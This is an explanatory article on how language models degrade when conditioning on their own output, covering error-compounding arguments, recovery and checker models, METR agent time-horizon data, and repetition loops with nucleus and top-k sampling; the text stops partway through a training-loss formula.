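# When language models feed on their own output: what keeps long chains of generation coherent

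## What happens when a language model's output becomes its next input?

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. To make the model write, software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Chatbots and coding agents write this way, and the longer they go on, the larger the share of their input they have written themselves.

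*Self-conditioning* means generating new output from a context that contains the model's own earlier output. A *chain* is a sequence of steps in which each step receives output from earlier ones. A chain is *coherent* as long as it stays consistent with its task and its earlier content, and still has some content. A coherent chain can still be incorrect, because it can stay consistent while building on a falsehood. Long chains can lose coherence, and one proposed remedy, borrowed from evolution, is to keep discarding bad outputs so that they can't accumulate. How well this works depends on what does the discarding and what information it uses.

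### Writing one token at a time

Nearly all current language models are autoregressive, meaning that they break the probability of a whole text into a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p_\theta(x_1 \dots x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training adjusts them to give existing text a high probability. *DiffSampling* (2025) points out that this makes the model a scorer of text, and that generating text is a further use of the same model. During training, the tokens before each prediction come from the dataset, but during generation more and more of them come from the model itself.

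There are two common ways to pick the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same input gives almost the same output every time. Sampling picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens.

The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can use at once, including the answer in progress, instructions, earlier messages, files and tool results. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives a limit of a million tokens for most recent Claude models. It also says that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, so a larger window doesn't guarantee that the model will use all the text reliably.

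### Why earlier output passes for fact

Nothing in the context window proves where a sentence came from. Chat software labels each message as the user's or the assistant's, but the label is also text, and developers can put any text under it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this causes trouble, using a game with two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's play. The model then plays without knowing where the prize is, and picks a box at random, say box 1. In its training data, the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there. So once "opened box 1" is in the record, the model assigns a probability of 1 to finding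 the prize. The probability should still be 1/2, because a random choice carries no information about where the prize is.

The remedy they derive is to treat the model's own choices as interventions, which statisticians write with a $do$-operator. An intervention tells you nothing about its own causes, so

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{open box 1}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{open box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

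On this account, a model should update on what happens after its action and never on the action itself, and the same applies to text it generates. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that happens to generate a claim that cheeseburgers are on the menu, treats that claim as evidence about the menu, and keeps bringing up cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it twice.

This argument holds only if some hidden factor guided the human authors and is missing from the model's input. If the menu is in the context, the problem goes away, because conditioning and intervening then give the same result.

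Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, give another reason why a smooth chain is poor evidence that the chain is still on course. A generated token has to fit the text before it, but it never has to fit an independent continuation, because the model writes the continuation to suit it. They let a model continue a human text for 32 tokens and then switched back to the original human wording. The more greedily the model had decoded, the more predictable its own passage was, and the harder it became to predict the first human token afterwards. Even random tokens disturbed the original continuation less than generated text did, arguably because fluent text leads towards a different continuation, while noise doesn't lead towards any in particular.

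Some assistant models, the kind most people use, can partly tell their own text from other models' text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of next-token distributions, which is low when the model is confident. Base models, which are trained only on raw text, showed essentially no difference between their own text and other models' text. The later training that turns a base model into an assistant created a difference in larger models. At around 70 billion parameters, assistant models had 0.1 to 0.4 nats less entropy (a nat is a unit of information) when continuing their own text, while at around 2 billion the difference was about zero. One 70-billion-parameter model could also report, when asked, that someone else had supplied the opening of its answer.

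So some recognition exists, but it shows up as extra confidence, when one would want the model to double-check its own claims. G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and models well behind the frontier, and they did not test agent runs, where a model's own text alternates with tool results and files.

### Three loops

Output can return as input on three quite different timescales.

| Loop | One step | What it carries forward |
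|---|---|---|
| Token loop | One token within an answer | The text so far |
| Call loop | One request to the model, in a conversation or agent run | The message history, a document, a summary or a memory file |
| Training loop | One generation of models | Weights, by way of published text |

In the token loop, software normally keeps every token the model produces. The model can write "that was wrong" a line later, but the wrong line stays in the context.

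The call loop is looser, and most of the engineering happens there. The usual interface to a model is stateless, meaning it stores nothing between requests, so the harness (the software around the model that supplies context, runs tools and applies checks) resends the history each time. Anthropic now offers a test version that stores a conversation briefly, but software still assembles the model's input document afresh for each call, so somebody has to decide what goes into it. For instance, the interface strips out the model's reasoning from earlier turns on older Claude models but keeps it by default on newer ones.

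*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) studies the leanest option, in which each call receives only a fixed instruction and the previous output. Agents more often keep some of the earlier information, but not all of it. With the feature described in Anthropic's *Compaction*, the model summarises the conversation once the input passes a threshold (150,000 tokens by default), and the API then drops everything before the summary. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes files that the model writes during one session and reads in the next, and recommends them for information that must survive summarising.

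The training loop takes months rather than seconds. People publish model-written text, and some of it ends up in the training data of later models, leaving a statistical trace in their weights. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, stresses that before the text reaches training, people choose what to publish, platforms rank it, and automated checks remove some of it. Without enough fresh human text or careful filtering, this loop can end in model collapse, a loss of diversity and quality over successive generations of models.

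### Three ways for a chain to go wrong

"Incoherence" covers wrong content, lost content and sameness, and an invented example shows how they differ. An engineer's report says that two of a bridge's fourteen supports have hairline cracks, that cars can keep using the bridge, and that lorries should stay off it until a second inspection in March. A model summarises the report, then summarises its own summary, and continues until it has written ten summaries. After the first call, each call receives only the previous summary.

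In round three, "hairline cracks in two supports" becomes "damage to two supports", and in round five it becomes "structural failure". Nothing in the input to later rounds contradicts this. By round six, the summary includes the false claim that the bridge is closed to all traffic, which is a reasonable inference from "structural failure".

The March inspection disappeared in round four, to save space. Every remaining sentence about it could still have been true, since the content is lost rather than wrong. No later round can recover the date except by a lucky guess, and there's a theorem behind this. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the distributions over summaries that result from two different original reports, and let $P$ be one more round of summarising. Geng and colleagues note that

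$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(XP \,\|\, YP) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(X \,\|\, Y),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how distinguishable two distributions are. If one report gave March and another gave June, further rounds can only leave their summaries as easy to tell apart as before, or make it harder.

By round eight the summary has become "The report highlights the importance of regular inspection and maintenance", which could describe any bridge, and rounds nine and ten repeat it almost word for word. This sameness occurs in real models too. When Geng and colleagues had the small model Qwen2.5-7B rephrase "We begin with a prologue" under greedy decoding, it produced "We start with a prologue", then the original sentence again, and kept alternating between the two. Sampling typically produced many more distinct sentences before a repeat. An attractor is a text, topic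 or style that chains from different starting points settle into.

These failures are worth distinguishing because fixing one can worsen another. Lowering the temperature reduces odd word choices but makes repetition set in sooner. A chain that repeats one sentence forever never contradicts itself, so a definition of coherence has to include some content as well as consistency.

### What evolution has to do with it

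Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and reproduction, which are among the conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. It can push a trait in one direction, as when taller is always better, or hold it in place, which is called stabilising selection. *The evolution of group differences in changing environments* (Harpak and Przeworski, 2021) defines stabilising selection as selection against values far from a trait's stable optimum. Its textbook example is birth weight, since babies who are much too light or heavy survive less often.

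Stabilizing selection matters here because it corrects deviations. Mutation and chance keep pushing a population's average for a trait away from the optimum. If variants that increase the trait happen to become more common, selection starts to favour variants that decrease it, according to *Population differentiation of polygenic score predictions under stabilizing selection*. The average therefore stays near the optimum even though mutation and chance continue to act on it.

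In language models, variation corresponds to sampling, inheritance to the context passed from one step to the next, and selection to whatever decides which outputs to keep and pass on. A *verifier* is the test, program, person or other model that accepts or rejects an output. Without a verifier, what remains is *drift*, gradual change that nobody asked for and nothing corrects.

The analogy is weakest exactly where people most want to use it. A single chain has no population. Each step produces one output and passes it on, good or bad, so there is nothing to select between. A harness can create a small population by drawing several candidates and keeping one, or by rejecting an output and trying again, but under greedy decoding the candidates would all be practically the same. The training loop fits the biology much better, since a body of published text really is a population. In the simplest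 version of his model, where each generation replaces the whole corpus with words drawn independently, Riis gets exactly the equations that geneticists use for random drift. (His models are simple word-sequence counters, so this is not a result about modern systems.)

The comparison with evolution is also imperfect because mutations are undirected, whereas a harness can prompt the model to fix specific faults in its last attempt, which resembles editing more than breeding.

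One less obvious part of the biology does apply to language models. Harpak and Przeworski emphasise that when the environment shifts, the genes underlying a trait can change quickly even though selection is keeping the trait at the same optimum. Similarly, a verifier constrains only what it checks. If it checks only the length of a summary, the summaries will be the right length, but their facts can drift as much as they could without the verifier.

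### Constraint, filter and external grounding

One way to try to fix the bridge summaries is to impose a *constraint*, which limits what the model can produce. Developers can already force output into a fixed data format, so every summary could have a field for the number of damaged supports and another for the next inspection date. This guarantees that a date appears, but not that it is correct. If an earlier summary has already dropped the March date, the required field may lead the model to invent one, replacing an omission with an error.

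A *filter* accepts or rejects the model's output without constraining how it is generated. The harness might draw five summaries per round and discard any that disagree with the previous one. That would catch abrupt errors but miss gradual ones, because each summary is compared only with the one before it. "Hairline cracks" could become "damage" and then "structural failure" without either change being large enough to reject. If all five candidates omit the inspection, the filter can at best reject them all.

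*External grounding* brings in information from outside the model, such as a source document, a measurement or a test result. Here it would mean supplying the engineer's report again in every round, so that the missing date is available and the filter has a fixed standard. Giving the fast-food chatbot the menu is the same fix. Storing the original isn't enough, though. Anthropic's chat app keeps the full history after summarising the earlier parts, but those parts help only when they are put back into the context.

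A memory file doesn't count as external grounding if the model wrote it from its own unchecked output. The file keeps information from being lost, but it preserves mistakes as well as facts. Anthropic advises developers to mark a software feature as complete only after an end-to-end test confirms that it works. Such a test is both a filter and external grounding, because it can reject the work and its result adds information that was not already in the context.

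## Must small errors ruin a long chain?

Checks, filters and source documents take time and money, so it matters how fast a chain goes wrong without them. According to one well-known argument, it goes wrong exponentially fast, however good the model is.

### The compounding argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the argument its usual form in 2023. Suppose every token has the same probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, whatever came before it. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

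$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n,$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows. If $e$ is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens almost never. LeCun accepts that training can make $e$ smaller, but thinks that only a model that doesn't write token by token could escape the decay. He was still calling autoregressive models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

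The same formula gives the length of chain a model can manage. Let $p = 1-e$ be the step accuracy, the probability that the model carries out a single step correctly. To find the length $H$ at which the chance of a flawless run has fallen to $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define horizon length as the number of steps a model can complete before its chance of a flawless run drops to a chosen level. If that level is 50%, a model with 99% step accuracy has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has a horizon of about 693. At 99% step accuracy, raising the level to 80% shortens the horizon to 22 steps, and raising it to 99% shortens it to a single step.

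Sinha and colleagues find this encouraging. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a short test, but it makes the feasible chain ten times longer. For a small error rate $e$, the 50% horizon is about $0.69/e$, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. For instance, extending the horizon from 64 steps to 128 requires raising step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%.

Under this formula, a chain will probably stay correct if $e$ is small compared with $1/n$. A model that gets a 1,000-token program right nine times out of ten already has an effective $e$ of about one in 10,000. To conclude that long chains are "doomed", one must also assume that training can't lower $e$ below some floor, or that people will always want chains longer than the current $e$ allows.

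### Which assumptions carry the weight

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. The formula also relies on an unstated assumption that every token matters.

Independence gets the most attention. In a 2024 interview, LeCun himself called it "a very strong assumption", as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records. But the argument can do without it. By the chain rule of probability,

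$$P(\text{all correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(\text{step } t \text{ correct} \mid \text{all earlier steps correct}),$$

and this holds however strongly the steps depend on each other. If the model has at least an $e$ chance of error at every step, even after a perfect start, the product can't exceed $(1-e)^n$.

Dependence helps only if a good start makes later errors rarer than average, which can easily happen. Suppose a model makes an error on 2% of steps in half its tasks and never makes one in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, so the simple formula predicts that 37% of its 100-step runs will be flawless, but 57% actually will be. At 500 steps, the formula predicts under 1%, but the true figure is still 50%.

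LeCun's own picture of errors looks like this mixture. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether the truth might exert a "gravitational pull", since the training data contains so much of it. LeCun replied that developers can train a model to handle perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the remaining questions are too numerous to cover. If so, $e$ is tiny for familiar prompts and large for unusual ones, so no single exponential describes both.

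The assumption of a constant error rate matters more. Let $e_t$ be the chance of an error at step $t$ when every earlier step was correct. An endless chain has a nonzero chance of staying correct exactly when the sum of all the $e_t$ is finite and no single $e_t$ equals 1. A rate that falls like $1/t^2$ has a finite sum. A rate that falls like $c/t$ doesn't, but the chance that the first $n$ steps are all correct then declines only as $n^{-c}$, much more slowly than an exponential. Not all measurements show a falling rate, though. Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy gets worse as a task goes on.

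In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that every token matters. They argue that most tokens follow from grammar and nearby words, and that only a few *key tokens*, such as a factual claim or a logical operator, depend on distant context. Their main figure comes from Fang and colleagues, who compared how well a model predicts each token with a long context and with a short one. The long context made a marked difference for about 9% of tokens in natural text. How well a model predicted those tokens correlated strongly with its performance on other tasks (the coefficient was about 0.96 in absolute value), while how well it predicted the other 91% was almost no guide to that performance.

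Arbuzov and colleagues therefore use two error rates:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $k$ is the number of key tokens. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens with 90 key tokens, a 1% error rate on those and no errors elsewhere. It is correct 40% of the time, against 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens carried the 1% risk.

If 9% of tokens are key at every length, success still decays exponentially, though the half-life grows from 69 tokens to about 770. The decay stops being exponential only if key tokens become rarer as a text gets longer and the error rate on the other tokens falls fast enough to become negligible. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that both happen. If the number of key tokens $k$ grows like the logarithm of the length $n$, the chance of success falls as a power of $n$. If a text needs only a fixed number of crucial decisions, reliability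 stops falling once the model has made them.

Arbuzov and colleagues offer mostly indirect support for this. They cite a compression method that shrinks the model's context by 99% and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy, and argue that this would be impossible unless $k$ were bounded. But the compression result concerns how much earlier text a model needs to read, while the formula concerns how many of the model's own tokens could ruin the answer. A digit in a sum may depend only on the line above it, yet an error in that digit can still make the total wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues describe the framework as a synthesis, "not a derivation", and note that nobody has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

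Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defends exponential decay with a more careful version of the argument. It measures the distance between the model's output and a reference answer, and counts the output as acceptable while the distance stays within a tolerance. For code, the distance might be the number of failed tests. Suppose that at every step, as long as the output is still acceptable, there is at least a probability $\epsilon$ that the next token will break the tolerance by itself. Then over $L$ tokens

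$$P(\text{acceptable}) \le \gamma(L)\, e^{-\epsilon L},$$

where $\gamma(L)$ is at most 1 and shrinks as smaller deviations use up the tolerance.

This version doesn't require errors to be independent, and it allows for paraphrase, because two wordings with the same meaning can have a distance of zero. But it assumes that adding tokens never brings the output closer to the reference, so later tokens never undo an error. That's true for a transcript that has to match word for word, but often false for a long calculation in which only the last line counts, because the model can find and correct a mistake. Majumdar would reply that under a semantic distance, an error counts only once the model has committed to a meaning from which it can't get back to the target. That makes the assumption true more or less by definition, but how often models make such errors can't be determined from the theorem.

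Majumdar also argues that errors spread differently in different kinds of text. In code, most dependencies are local (a bracket and its partner, a variable and its type), so an error tends to affect only nearby text. In a poem, rhyme and tone connect distant lines, so an early error can affect the whole poem. This is plausible, but the mathematics supports it only weakly. Majumdar proves that $\gamma(L)$ is at least $e^{-c_1 L}$ for local dependencies and at most $2e^{-c_2 L}$ for dense ones. Both bounds decay exponentially, so whether code does better depends on the two constants, which Majumdar doesn't estimate.

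Arbuzov et al. and Majumdar therefore don't refute each other. They make different assumptions about whether the error rate has a floor and whether a chain can recover, and those assumptions determine whether the exponential appears.

### What recovery changes

Miranda proposes a simple rival to $(1-e)^n$, in which a chain is either on track or off it. At each step, a chain that is on track leaves with probability $e$, and a chain that is off track returns with probability $r$. If $a_t$ is the probability of being on track at step $t$, then

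$$a_{t+1} = (1-e)\,a_t + r\,(1-a_t).$$

In the long run $a_{t+1}$ and $a_t$ are equal, and solving for that value gives

$$a^* = \frac{r}{e+r}.$$

A chain that starts on track approaches this level as $a_t = a^* + (1-a^*)(1-e-r)^t$. The results for an error rate of 1% are:

| Chance of recovery per step, $r$ | Average length of an excursion | On track at step 100 | On track in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
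| 0 | Endless | 37% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 39% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 57% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 95% | 95% |

The error rate is the same in every row. With no recovery, the model reduces to LeCun's formula. Any recovery makes the decay level off above zero, and at $r = 0.2$ length hardly matters.

The 95% figure, however, is the chance of being on track at a given step, while the chance of never having gone off track is still $(1-e)^n$. With $r = 0.2$, a chain of 1,000 steps goes off track nine or ten times on average. This may be fine for a proof or a program that a person will read only at the end, but it's less acceptable for an agent that sends emails or deletes files along the way. If one off-track step in a hundred does permanent damage, the chance of avoiding such damage falls exponentially, with a half-life of about 1,500 steps. That is still more than twenty times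 the half-life of 69 steps without recovery.

The value $r = 0.2$ is not a measurement. Miranda suggests fitting both models to success rates at different lengths but gives no results yet. Miranda has in mind recovery through a strict checker, such as the one in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The checker rejects an invalid step so that the software can back up and try again. A model can also catch its own errors, but its tendency to treat its earlier output as evidence is a reason to expect a lower $r$ without an external check.

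Even a checker leaves some compounding in place. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop that checks each step and retries it from the last accepted state, up to $R$ times. Suppose the checker rejects an attempt with probability at most $\rho$, and at most a share $\alpha$ of the results it accepts are wrong. The chance that all $N$ steps are right is then at least

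$$\left[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\right]^N.$$

Retrying makes $\rho^R$ shrink quickly but does not reduce $\alpha$, since a wrong result that passes the check goes into the next step. To guarantee 95% reliability over 100 steps, $\alpha$ has to be below about 0.05%, or one wrong acceptance in 2,000. This is the old formula with the checker's misses in place of the model's errors. It describes the worst case, in which accepted errors are permanent, so a system that can repair errors later may do better.

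### When one mistake leads to more

The two-state model assumes that recovery is equally likely whatever has gone wrong so far. In practice a context full of mistakes might produce more of them. Liu and colleagues sketch this possibility in an appendix. Let $\bar q$ be the chance of an error at a step when everything before it is correct, and let each earlier error add to the risk in proportion to a coefficient $c$:

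$$q_t \approx \bar q + c\sum_{j<t} q_j.$$

Subtracting this equation from the one for the next step leaves $q_{t+1} - q_t \approx c\,q_t$, so the error rate grows by a factor of $1+c$ at each step:

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}.$$

With $\bar q = 1\%$ and $c = 0.05$, the chance of an error at each step rises to 11% by step 50, and the first 50 steps contain about two errors on average, compared with half an error if $c$ were 0. The formula gives a probability of 1 by step 95 and is meaningless after that. Liu and colleagues call the recurrence qualitative and did not fit it to any data. It assumes that every past error stays in the context and keeps the same influence indefinitely, but models may pay less attention to distant text, and steps differ in difficulty.

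This feedback doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, which is still $(1-\bar q)^n$, because a run with no errors has nothing to feed back. After the first error, it causes more errors and makes recovery less likely, so it does the most harm in tasks where the chain could otherwise have recovered. It also makes early correction more valuable than late correction, provided that the correction removes the mistake from the context or at least cancels its influence.

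### What agents' success rates show

Some field evidence measures length in a different unit, the time a human expert would need to complete a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, uses this unit to track the length of task that AI agents can complete. METR has agents attempt each task several times, scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve of success against task length. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. Agents usually work much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent runs for two hours.

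Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), noticed that the compounding formula fits METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve does. Ord assumed a constant hazard: for every minute of human work in the task, an agent that has got that far has the same chance of failing. Success on a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR's figures were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That is a ratio of a quarter, which Ord considered close enough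 given the noise.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate would then give 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

Ord has since changed his mind. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for survival data that lets the hazard change over time. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

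$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}.$$

If $k = 1$ the hazard is constant, and if $k < 1$ it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result and put typical agents at about 0.6. These values imply quite different success rates away from the 50% horizon:

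| Task length | Constant hazard ($k=1$) | Typical agent ($k=0.6$) | Human ($k=0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

So agents do better on very long tasks than simple compounding predicts, and worse on short ones. Newer models have longer horizons because their hazard is lower throughout a task. Hamilton found no sign that $k$ improves with model size.

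A falling hazard could mean that agents recover from errors, as Hamilton is inclined to think. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if no agent ever recovered, for the same reason that the mixture of 0% and 2% error rates did above. Ord had raised this possibility in 2025. METR's scores also record only whether an attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong, so the apparent change in hazard over time comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. Hamilton points out that length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in this data. The result is evidence against a single constant error rate for all tasks, but it is weak evidence about what happens within any one chain.

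The data are even less informative about high reliability. METR's own curve is log-logistic, $S(t) = 1/(1+(t/T_{50})^\beta)$, and it fits about as well as the Weibull. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve fit better for seven models. But Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. METR (2026) says that fitting 99% horizons would require much larger and better benchmarks, with around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths and far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Many jobs that people would like to hand over to models need that sort of reliability.

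The trend in 50% horizons is clearer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, about twelve times Ord's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the hazard is constant, the failure rate per minute of human work would have fallen by a factor of about twelve. Even if it isn't constant, the error rate has not been stuck at a fixed minimum.

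The exact figure is less reliable. METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the Opus 4.6 figure to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The task lengths are also rough, since about a fifth of individual human timings are off by more than a factor of three.

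Small samples can distort the fit too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six samples between two and four hours. The tasks are also mostly software and research work. When METR applied the same method to visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

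Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be very easy for it. As a check, METR replaced all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Without the easy failures flattening it, the fitted curve dropped more steeply at the long end, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. These failures barely matter to someone who wants one short job done, but in a chain of a hundred short jobs, a 1% failure rate on each leaves a 37% chance that all succeed, unless something catches the failures along the way.

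## Do a model's own repetitions and mistakes make more of them likely?

Liu and colleagues only sketched the feedback in which each past error makes the next one more likely. Editing a model's context and seeing how the next output changes can test for this feedback directly. The first such experiments studied repetition, because repeated sentences are much easier to count than mistakes.

### Why a repeated sentence becomes more probable

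In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening of a spoof news story about unicorns in the Andes. They generated the rest with beam search, which keeps several partial texts and looks for the continuation with the highest overall probability. The output repeated the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico over and over. GPT-2 generally gave well-formed text high probabilities, but it gave the highest to long texts that were generic and repetitive. For the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones, the phrase also became more probable each time it was repeated.

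Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect more systematically. They compared, for example, the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". Their model was about the size of the larger GPT-2s and was trained on Wikipedia articles, where a sentence almost never repeats the one before it (about 0.02% of the time). They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random words, and repeated each one up to 100 times in the context. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further copies raised the probabilities more, until they levelled off.

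With repetition, the probability of sentences that started out probable rose faster and reached higher levels. This makes greedy decoding especially prone to loops, because it writes probable sentences to begin with. After a few repeats, the most probable next token, which greedy decoding always picks, is usually the one that continues the repetition.

Models learn this even though their training text hardly ever repeats a sentence. Xu and colleagues suggest that they learn a shortcut from names and set phrases, which do recur in real documents. When the last few words have appeared before, whatever followed them last time is a good guess. In their account, the model applies the same shortcut to whole sentences, where a human writer would see that another copy adds nothing.

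### What random sampling fixes and what it costs

Choosing tokens at random breaks the copying but can also derail the text. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled the unicorn story from GPT-2's full distribution, it turned into nonsense about Bolivian cattle and TV reporters. They blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that each get a tiny probability but together get too much. If bad tokens had a combined 1% chance at every step, a 200-token passage would contain at least one of them 87% of the time. That token then stays in the context and influences the tokens after it. GPT-2 assigned lower probabilities to text sampled this way than to human text, which Holtzman and colleagues took as a sign that the model was creating contexts it couldn't easily recover from.

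Their remedy, *nucleus sampling*, cuts off the tail before drawing a token. The software sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set $V^{(p)}$ whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen $p$, and rescales:

$$P'(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)/p' & \text{if } x \in V^{(p)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $p'$ is the total probability of the set. Suppose $p = 0.9$. If one token has a probability of 95%, the set contains only that token, and if 1,000 tokens are equally likely, it contains 900 of them.

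An older method, top-$k$ sampling, always keeps the same number of tokens. With $k = 40$, it would keep 39 poor tokens when one token has 95% of the probability, and rescaling would make each of them slightly more probable. When 1,000 tokens are equally good, it would exclude 960 of them. Lowering the temperature keeps every token but changes their probabilities. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before converting scores into probabilities, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities. This shrinks the tail, but it also makes the most probable tokens more probable, which brings back the loops.

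In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) studied constraints on sampling such as nucleus sampling. They proved that discarding every token below a probability threshold can ensure that each sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution, which the model approximates. Each sampled token is then a possible continuation, but it may still be the wrong one. In a sentence about which vehicles must stay off the bridge, "cars" and "lorries" could both be sampled, even if only lorries are banned.

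Finlayson and colleagues note that a threshold also discards some tokens that are real possibilities. An unusual surname, for example, can be the right word and still fall below the threshold. They recovered some of these tokens by exploiting a known source of model error called the softmax bottleneck. A model's output layer has too few dimensions to represent every possible distribution over the vocabulary, and they used this fact to prove that certain tokens were valid without using a threshold. The resulting method did better in human and automatic evaluations of open-ended text generated with little randomness.

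Sampling also doesn't help a model use more of what it has written. In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, Guan and Huang (2023) found that a small GPT-2 used about the last 50 tokens to predict new words and the last 160 to predict words that were already in the text. The range for new words stayed short with every decoding method they tried. They concluded that sampling avoids loops only because it adds randomness.

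### Exposure bias is only part of the cause

Language models are trained on human text but generate by continuing their own, a mismatch researchers call *exposure bias*. A model never sees its own mistakes in training, so it doesn't learn how to continue after one. According to Sinha and colleagues, Ranzato and colleagues proposed in 2015 to fix this mismatch with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own output. If exposure bias explained repetition, loops would come from small errors that accumulate and make the text less and less like anything in the training data.

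Guan and Huang tested whether GPT-2 favors repetition even when its context contains none of its own output. They gave it human-written text and recorded which token it ranked first at each position. Early in training, the top-ranked token at about 90% of positions was one that had already appeared in the text. This bias faded with more training, but at the point where developers would normally stop, the model still predicted far more repeats than the human text contained. The model therefore favors repetition before it has written anything, so exposure bias (the mismatch between training on human text and generating from its own output) can't be the whole cause.

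The training data strongly affected how often the model fell into loops. Guan and Huang trained the same model on three datasets of 20,000 examples each and generated text from each version with greedy decoding. Loops appeared in 60% of the texts when the training data was ordinary Wikipedia extracts, 96% when it was random sentences strung together, and under 2% when it was random sentences selected so that neighbours shared almost no words.

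Developers can also train against self-reinforcement directly. Xu and colleagues took their trained model and gave it further training on artificial texts that repeat one sentence many times. For each token, they used the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\bigl(1 - |P_n - \lambda P_{n-1}|\bigr),$$

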